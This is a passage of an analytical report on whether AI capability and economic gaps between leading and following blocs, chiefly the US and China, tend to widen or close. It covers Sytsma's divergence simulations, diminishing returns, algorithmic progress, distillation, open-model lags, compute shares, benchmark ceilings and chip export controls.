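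The feedback ranges also make divergence more likely. β and ρ are each drawn from between 0 and 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of a and b cannot exceed 0.108 when both are negative. Sytsma acknowledges that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and uses the full range, from no feedback to very strong feedback, to avoid ruling anything out.

Fast copying, however, falls outside Sytsma's ranges. In Gan's model, copying alone closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining capability gap each month, enough to halve it in six or seven months. With the most negative a that Sytsma allows, halving a technology gap takes 2.3 years. The comparison is rough, because Gan measures capability on a different scale, treats the leader's own progress separately, and takes the figure from a scenario, not from observation. Still, the simulations barely cover a world in which AI methods spread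 within months.

The results are more informative when the runs are split by whether the technology lead reinforces itself, which happens when a is positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive a, so nearly four in five of those reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about one in 18. These two shares still depend on the other ranges, but not on how many draws had a positive a. The second share is therefore more relevant than the table for someone who thinks that AI will not greatly speed up its own improvement.

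In 80 of those 82 runs, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware. The development flywheel alone produced the gap in only two, because a leader that deploys so much AI usually runs out of spare hardware first. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years when a was positive and 14.5 years otherwise.

### What the follower can do

To test whether a follower could escape, Sytsma also took each run that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich, changed some parameters, and continued the simulation from there.

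One set of changes, full-stack denial, models a follower that tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The follower would have to control something the leader needed, such as chipmaking machines. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers a by 0.04 and c by 0.02. The other set, ecosystem containment, models an attempt to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. Its medium version cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers b by 0.02. For both sets, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

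| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, positive a | Hundredfold gap avoided, negative a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

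When a was positive, even strong denial rarely worked, and when it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. This is partly because strong denial was assumed to lower a by only 0.06, which is enough to make about one in eight of the positive values in the range negative. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have done better in the simulation, but Sytsma had no data on how much a real policy could achieve.

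The 20-year limit also makes the policies in the right-hand column look more effective than they are. Runs with a negative a reach the hundredfold gap later, so a delay of a few years can push that point past the end of the simulation, and the gap is then counted as avoided. The limit explains only part of the result, since 85.5 percent of these runs ended with a gap of less than fiftyfold under strong denial. The column is based on only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little.

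These successes are hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, under which the follower cannot restore the balance. In the simulations, Sytsma treated a leader as having this advantage if the equations made its lead grow. Yet in more than nine-tenths of the runs with a negative a, a strong enough policy prevented the hundredfold gap even after the leader had become five times as rich. A growing lead is therefore weaker evidence of lasting dominance than the term "decisive economic advantage" suggests.

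Sytsma's main policy conclusion is that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. The evidence is clearest when a is positive. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, but only 11.5 percent if it began at the fivefold mark, and its success fell quickly as the gap grew. When a was negative, strong denial worked almost equally well from any early starting point, and tripling the strength of denial at the fivefold mark raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent. A follower in that position might do better to spend a year preparing a strong policy than to rush out a weak one. It would first need to know whether a was positive or negative, and Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment is growing, how much income goes into hardware, and how much AI models improve through use.

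### If catch-up depends on distance

The equations are linear, so a, b and c stay the same however wide the gaps become. Sytsma notes that catch-up might instead strengthen as the gap widens, as it does in Gan's model. The lead would then eventually stop growing, although it might be very large by then.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, deployment has no effect on it, and a is 0.1. If a stays constant, the leader's technology is about 170 times as good after 20 years. If a falls by 0.05 for each unit of gap, it is about 5 times as good after 20 years and never exceeds 7.4 times as good. This small change in the formula removes nearly all of the divergence, yet the two versions are hard to tell apart in the first few years.

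Catch-up might also strengthen as the gap widens, but too little to stop the gap from growing. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two formulas for how much a follower gains from copying. Suppose the leader's productivity grows by 3 percent a year and the follower's own research adds 0.5 percent a year to its productivity. In the first formula, copying adds 2 percent × (R − 1), where R is the leader's productivity divided by the follower's. Once R reaches 2.25, copying adds 2.5 percent, and the follower grows as fast as the leader. In the second formula, copying adds 2 percent × (1 − 1/R), which is always less than 2 percent, so the follower grows by less than 2.5 percent a year and keeps falling further behind.

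Benhabib and Spiegel tested the formulas on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the second fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. In 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below that year's threshold. We can therefore infer little from this about China or Europe, whose people have far more schooling, unless AI has a similar threshold in something else, such as computing power.

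### Two blocs, one workforce and no armies

Dividing the world into two blocs is reasonable for the production of AI models. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample and American ones released 68, about 90 percent between them. The division is less reasonable for everything else that goes into a lead, because countries outside the two blocs make essential equipment, buy AI services and can choose sides. The two-bloc model leaves out these countries and trade in goods.

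The simulations also give all the boosts to the same bloc, while the real position is more mixed. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the Chinese and American economies, describes the United States as ahead in finance and advanced chips, and China as strong in the pace of its model improvements and in its growing domestic market for AI applications. Sytsma's equations allow for such a split. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, the bloc with the larger product of technology and deployment wins. If one bloc has twice the technology quality but the other has three times the deployment, the second bloc pulls ahead and eventually leads in technology too.

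Another assumption is that AI can replace people in every kind of work. An appendix to the report relaxes this and finds that the leader's advantage can shrink or grow as a result. Suppose the leader has AI equivalent to 9 workers for each human worker, and the follower has AI equivalent to 1. If AI replaces people perfectly, the leader has 10/2, or 5, times as much effective labour per person. If the two are only partial substitutes (with an elasticity of substitution of 2), the ratio falls to 4. But if the figures are 1 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, imperfect substitution raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3, because the first units of AI are especially valuable when they do work that people do badly.

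Finally, the model leaves out military power and assumes that AI systems do what their owners intend. Sytsma leaves open whether a bloc could turn economic dominance into political or military dominance. If a leader had a hundred times the follower's income and invested a tenth of its own income in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware every year. A follower that relied on nuclear deterrence would have to hide its weapons from a rival that could outspend it a hundred to one on sensors.

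## Whether AI progress has widened or narrowed gaps so far

In Sytsma's simulations, the outcome depended mostly on whether a technology gap tends to grow or fade by itself. Nobody has measured that tendency directly, but more than a decade of competition between AI developers with very different budgets provides mixed evidence. Trailing developers have stayed within months of the best released models, while the largest companies' share of the world's computing power has grown.

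### Cheaper computing

The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falls like this to two causes. The number of calculations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and about every nine months better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed for the ImageNet task. Together, these rates would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

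Falling costs allow more developers to reach a given capability (the access effect). They also allow each developer to reach a higher capability with the same budget (the performance effect), so the largest spenders still tend to reach new capabilities first.

Suppose a hypothetical capability would cost $1 billion to train today, and this cost falls tenfold every two years. A company with $100 million reaches the capability in year 2, a company with $10 million in year 4, and a research group with $100,000 in year 8. By year 8, the first company can train models that would cost $1 trillion today. Its budget is still ten times the second company's, and its time lead over that company is still two years. If costs fell tenfold every year instead, the budget ratio would stay the same but the time lead would shrink to one year, as in Kokotajlo's example of a wind that pushes both cars.

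The largest developers have increased their training budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. They also share less of what they learn. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4. Both changes widen the gap, because followers have neither the larger budgets nor the unpublished methods.

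A performance ceiling narrows the gap between developers. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves accuracy on that task, and anyone can catch up. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a tiny advantage can still be very valuable in direct competition. For example, a share-trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit.

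### Diminishing returns

The strongest argument that gaps will close comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compared a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Their measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. They used a published formula for loss:

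L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of calculations used in training, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove. Each tenfold increase in C removes 30 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each further improvement of the same size takes more computing than the last.

In the model, the number of calculations a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year as chips improve, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective each year. The meek developer's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective computing power grows 14-fold a year. The table applies these figures to two developers who both start with $1,000.

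| Year | Ratio of effective computing power | Difference in loss | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 18.6 years |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. The ratio and the time lead grow as long as the leader keeps raising its spending. It could not keep this up for 20 years, because by then it would be spending about $114 trillion. If spending stopped growing in year 5, the follower would stay 4.7 years behind, and the difference in loss would still shrink.

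The prediction of convergence depends on a small difference in loss being unimportant. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson tested this by calculating how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better, with a 5 percent chance of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) when the gap is widest and about 220, less than a page, in year 20. A human reader would need far more text, but some difference between the models would remain.

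They also looked at real models. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best model at any price. But the gap appeared steady or widening when they compared models by size. They were unsure whether their argument applies to newer training methods, because a model that only imitates human text runs out of things to learn from it, while one that learns by trial and error may keep acquiring skills that no human text contains.

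A year later, much of the same team generalised the result in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proving that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow.

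Whether the gap in chess has closed depends on how it is measured. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so it has caught up with a supercomputer at beating people. But the supercomputer may still win when the two machines play each other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* excludes such contests from its proofs because the result depends on both players' abilities, not on one player's computing power.

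### Algorithms that work better at scale

*Meek Models* assumes that small developers get the full benefit of better algorithms. Its figure for that benefit, 2.8-fold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), whose estimates imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain and concluded that small developers had received only a fraction of it.

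The researchers first removed improvements from a small modern language model, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the computing. Together, they cut the computing needed by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested brought the total to less than 100-fold, which left more than 99 percent of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unaccounted for.

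The team then compared two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which is the basis of today's models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. If the trend continued to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, roughly the scale of a typical notable model in 2023 (the very largest used far more), switching to the Transformer would have cut the computing needed by a factor of 352.

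| Source of the gain | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two savings grow with the size of the model, and they account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in computer chips. Published inventions were available to everyone, but they were therefore worth far more to companies that could afford large models.

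The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the difference. Ho and colleagues had allowed for gains that grow with scale in some of their statistical models and found the effect negligible, although they used published results rather than controlled experiments.

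*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading, which is that algorithms may favour large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked at that scale. If so, researchers limited to small computers might have found more methods that help small models. The past advantage of large developers would then reflect where research effort went, and a determined follower could direct its own effort differently.

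A rough calculation suggests that, given this finding, the gap in loss would be wider and last longer than forecast but would still close eventually. If the meek developer's algorithms improved only 20-fold per decade while the leader's still improved 2.8-fold a year, the difference in loss would peak at about 0.41 instead of 0.20, and in year 20 it would be 0.12 instead of 0.01. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because $1,000 pays for a much larger training run than the one behind the 20-fold figure.

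### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can also learn from the leader's models directly. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Training on the teacher's worked solutions takes much less computation than having the student try thousands of approaches and rewarding the few that succeed. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A rival can do the same through the leader's paid service, unless the leader notices and blocks it.

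Distillation spares the follower much of the research the leader had to do, but it can't begin until the leader gives outsiders access to its model. If collecting that model's answers and training a student model on them takes three months, a follower that relies on distillation alone will always be at least three months behind the latest release. The student also learns little about subjects that the follower didn't ask about or that the teacher model refused to answer questions about. The follower needs its own research to overtake the leader.

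### Months behind the best released model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas people can use a closed model only through services its developer controls. The best open models in 2026 have been Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between the two countries. In Epoch AI's data for the spring, the best closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, scored slightly below the best open one, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

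Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Its earlier comparison, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the gap at three months and about 7 points. The gap therefore grew slightly in both time and points. The growth may not be real, because the uncertainty range for the newer point gap, 7 to 11, includes the older figure.

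The time lead also depends on how strictly one defines catching up. Epoch estimates each model's score many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. The leading score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, which fits the six-month figure better.

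In its own tests in April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese open model from June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from February.

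In July 2026, AISI estimated GLM-5.2's cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, with the longer lag on AISI's cyber ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives two later figures, one for hacking and one for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Tester | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open or Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
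| CAISI | April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These are all leads in time, and they show no clear trend. AISI's comparison suggests the cyber gap narrowed, since its range for 2025 was 6 to 10 months. Epoch's October figure is near the top of AISI's newer range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap widened again.

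These lags also measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if the follower keeps to the leader's path at a fixed delay. But by year 10 in the model with a meek developer, the leader had passed the follower's level 4.8 years earlier, and the follower would need another 9.3 years to reach the leader's year-10 level.

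A sudden jump at the frontier can also make the time lag and the score gap diverge. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that, like Epoch's, combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to compare models in mid-June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag was accurate, but it didn't show how long an open model would take to gain the other 9 points.

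Even when the lag between open-weight and frontier models is measured in time, its trend can depend on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, replaced Artificial Analysis's index with Epoch's in a graph of the lag. The lag seemed to collapse in the most recent months on the first index but not on the second. The post suggests that the way the first index adds up scores may have caused the collapse.

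### One model, two verdicts

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, based on tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or program that users see) in which it had overtaken Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the same model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. This is compatible with the coding result, because a developer can catch up in one skill and not in another. The coding result was also only a ranking, so it shows who is in front but doesn't measure the lead as a ratio, a difference or a length of time.

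The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the weak hacking results. American companies train their models to refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good examples to learn from. Outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. If this explanation is right, distillation closes gaps fastest in the skills that leading companies sell most freely, and a narrow gap in everyday coding is poor evidence of a narrow gap in skills that matter in a conflict.

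### Shares of computing power

The gaps in computing power are much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The estimate includes chips that China makes itself.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore led by a ratio of about 14. According to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. If Colossus 2 grew by the same percentage, the ratio would stay at about 14, but the difference would rise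 from about 1.1 million chips to 1.9 million.

These figures compare two buildings, and a country could have more total computing power by running many smaller ones. Chip production is a better guide to what comes next. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Nvidia's ratio lead would then rise from more than 25 to about 100.

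That ratio has two parts, which are moving in opposite directions. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Memory supply alone therefore overstates how much Huawei is catching up. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia a 99-fold advantage, which agrees with the forecast that Huawei's output will be about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

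Computing power is also becoming more concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, an increase from 1.7 to 2.4 times everyone else's combined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Funds for further expansion are also uneven, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

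Chinese developers are only months behind despite having much less computing power. *Meek Models* assumes a 3.9-fold yearly improvement. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would be about 17 months behind, roughly two to four times the measured lags. The measured lags are shorter partly because national totals include computers that serve customers or do other work, and a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough of them for one large training run.

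Algorithmic progress alone does not explain how closely some individual models have matched the leaders. According to Epoch's data, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about an eleventh of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, they should have reduced the computation needed by only about 1.6-fold between the two releases. Distillation could account for some of the remaining sevenfold reduction. Kimi K2.5 may also be weaker than its score suggests, and Epoch describes its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative.

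A country that can train a good model with less computing power may still be unable to run it at scale. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is stronger. A six-month lag in the best model would therefore understate the gap in any contest that depends on the total amount of AI work, such as searching millions of programs for flaws.

### Tests with a ceiling

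A benchmark capped at 100 percent understates the gap between models that both score near the cap. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
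| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

On the mathematics and science tests, the models look almost equal because both can answer nearly every question. The harder tests leave room for the stronger model to score higher. Averaging all five differences gives a gap of about 18 points, and adding more easy tests would make the gap look smaller without any change in the models.

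To reduce this problem, CAISI and Epoch estimate each model's underlying ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. On CAISI's scale, as with chess ratings, a difference in points corresponds to a ratio of odds. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent. The method still needs some tasks that the best model fails, because no statistical method can distinguish two models that solve every task.

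A small gap in accuracy between two near-perfect systems can have large consequences in long tasks, because mistakes accumulate. In an invented example, the follower makes a mistake in 10 percent of steps and the leader in 1 percent, and any mistake ruins the job. Later, both make a tenth as many mistakes.

| | Follower | Leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step, at first | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
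| Accuracy per step, later | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest job with an even chance of success, at first | 7 steps | 69 steps | 62 steps |
| Longest job with an even chance of success, later | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |

The gap in accuracy between the two models has shrunk to a tenth of its former size, while the gap in the length of job they can complete has grown tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what the user needs. A programmer who checks the work every few hours will see a shrinking difference between the models, but one who wants to leave a model working alone for as long as possible will see a growing one.

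Developers can also raise scores by training their models for well-known tests. PortBench is private, which may be one reason GLM-5.2 does much worse on it than on the public test of software repair. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month figure may be too low.

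### Models that the public cannot use

Published comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Epoch includes a model only if enough public results exist to score it, and leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or competitive reasons. In CAISI's table, for example, the best publicly released model on ExploitBench was GPT-5.5, with 40.7 percent. Without the restricted Mythos Preview, the American lead over GLM-5.2 would have been 19 points instead of 36.

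Measuring a time lead by release dates introduces an error equal to the difference between how long the leader and the follower wait to release their models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The release dates are four months apart, but the real lag was seven months. If both companies had waited four months, the release dates would also have been seven months apart.

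Whether the hidden part of the lead matters depends on who can use it. A company defending itself against ordinary criminals needs to know what released models can do, because those are what most criminals have. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and a government might get access before anyone else. If leading companies hold their best models back for longer as those models become more dangerous, the real gap could grow even as the published gap shrinks.

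## Chip exports, races and slowdowns

China's shortage of computing power is partly the result of American export controls. These controls were once meant to keep the United States only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that aim in a September 2022 speech (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He argued that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so much else depends on them.

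Sullivan called the old approach a "sliding scale", because competitors could buy better chips as American ones improved. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as powerful as the last. If a rival may always buy chips that are two generations old, the leader's best chips stay four times as powerful as the rival's, and the rival's chips still double in power with every generation. If the government instead freezes the limit at today's level, the leader's best chips will be five generations ahead after three more generations, and 32 times as powerful. The rival's absolute power then stops growing, unless it can make better chips itself.

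The new aim sets no limit on the size of the lead. A government that wants to be two generations ahead can still earn revenue by selling anything older, but one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to block every sale that helps its rival at all. Sullivan did not say how much revenue a slightly larger lead was worth.

### Approved, not shipped

The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, its last month, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for such chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That year the Trump administration also loosened some controls on China. Security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration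 called the move "a strategic misstep" in a protest letter quoted in Phenomenal World (2025).

After a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. From January 2026, officials reviewed applications one by one. The chips are made in Taiwan but had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The policy let China buy older chips but not the newest ones, so it was closer to the old sliding scale than to Sullivan's aim.

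Few of these chips reached China at first. A committee of the House of Representatives released records of licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026, which list the chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

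By then the Chinese government was also blocking the trade. It withheld approval for large-scale imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 does about as many calculations a second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly seven times the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's data centre in Horinger.

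The effect of chip exports on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends on how many chips reach China and who would otherwise have bought them. In the following example, the seven-to-one starting ratio comes from Epoch's estimate, and the other figures are invented. The United States starts with computing power equal to 14 million H200s, and China starts with the equivalent of 2 million.

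| H200s delivered to China | American ratio lead if Nvidia makes extra chips for China | American ratio lead if American buyers go without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 600,000 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 879,000 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

On these figures, delivering every approved chip would have cut the ratio by about a third, but deliveries on the scale Reuters described would hardly have changed it. The effect would also shrink over time if both countries kept adding newer chips from other sources.

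### Dependence or catching up?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, had argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". One version of this argument is that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will keep using them, leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers and less money to improve. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) claims more broadly that the contest will depend largely on which country can innovate and spread its technology around the world fastest.

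Opponents of the sales answer that China is short of chips now and that buying them would help it catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chinese executives have said much the same. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been.

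Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. But each could be right about a different period. In an invented example, Chinese chipmakers produce 1 unit of computing power this year and double their output every year if American chips are unavailable. If the United States sells China 3 units a year, Chinese makers lose customers and their output grows by only 50 percent a year.

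| Year | China's total supply so far, without American sales | China's total supply so far, with American sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 31 | 28.2 |

The sales leave China stronger for four years and weaker from the fifth. They also let the United States threaten to stop selling, because if it did so in year 5, China would be making about 5 units a year itself instead of 16. Someone who expects AI to decide the contest between the two countries within three years should therefore oppose the sales, while someone who expects it to last decades might support them.

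This defence of the sales works only if the sales slow Chinese chipmakers down, which seems doubtful in 2026. Epoch's forecasts suggest that a lack of memory chips limits Huawei more than a lack of customers does. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, American chips add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's output. The Chinese government can also protect its chipmakers by restricting imports, as it has done, so the United States cannot make China dependent on American chips unless the Chinese government cooperates.

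Export controls have not kept Chinese developers from staying within months of the best American models, which weakens the case for the controls. The controls may have done more to limit how many copies of their models Chinese companies can run. According to CSIS, Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, predicted in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term.

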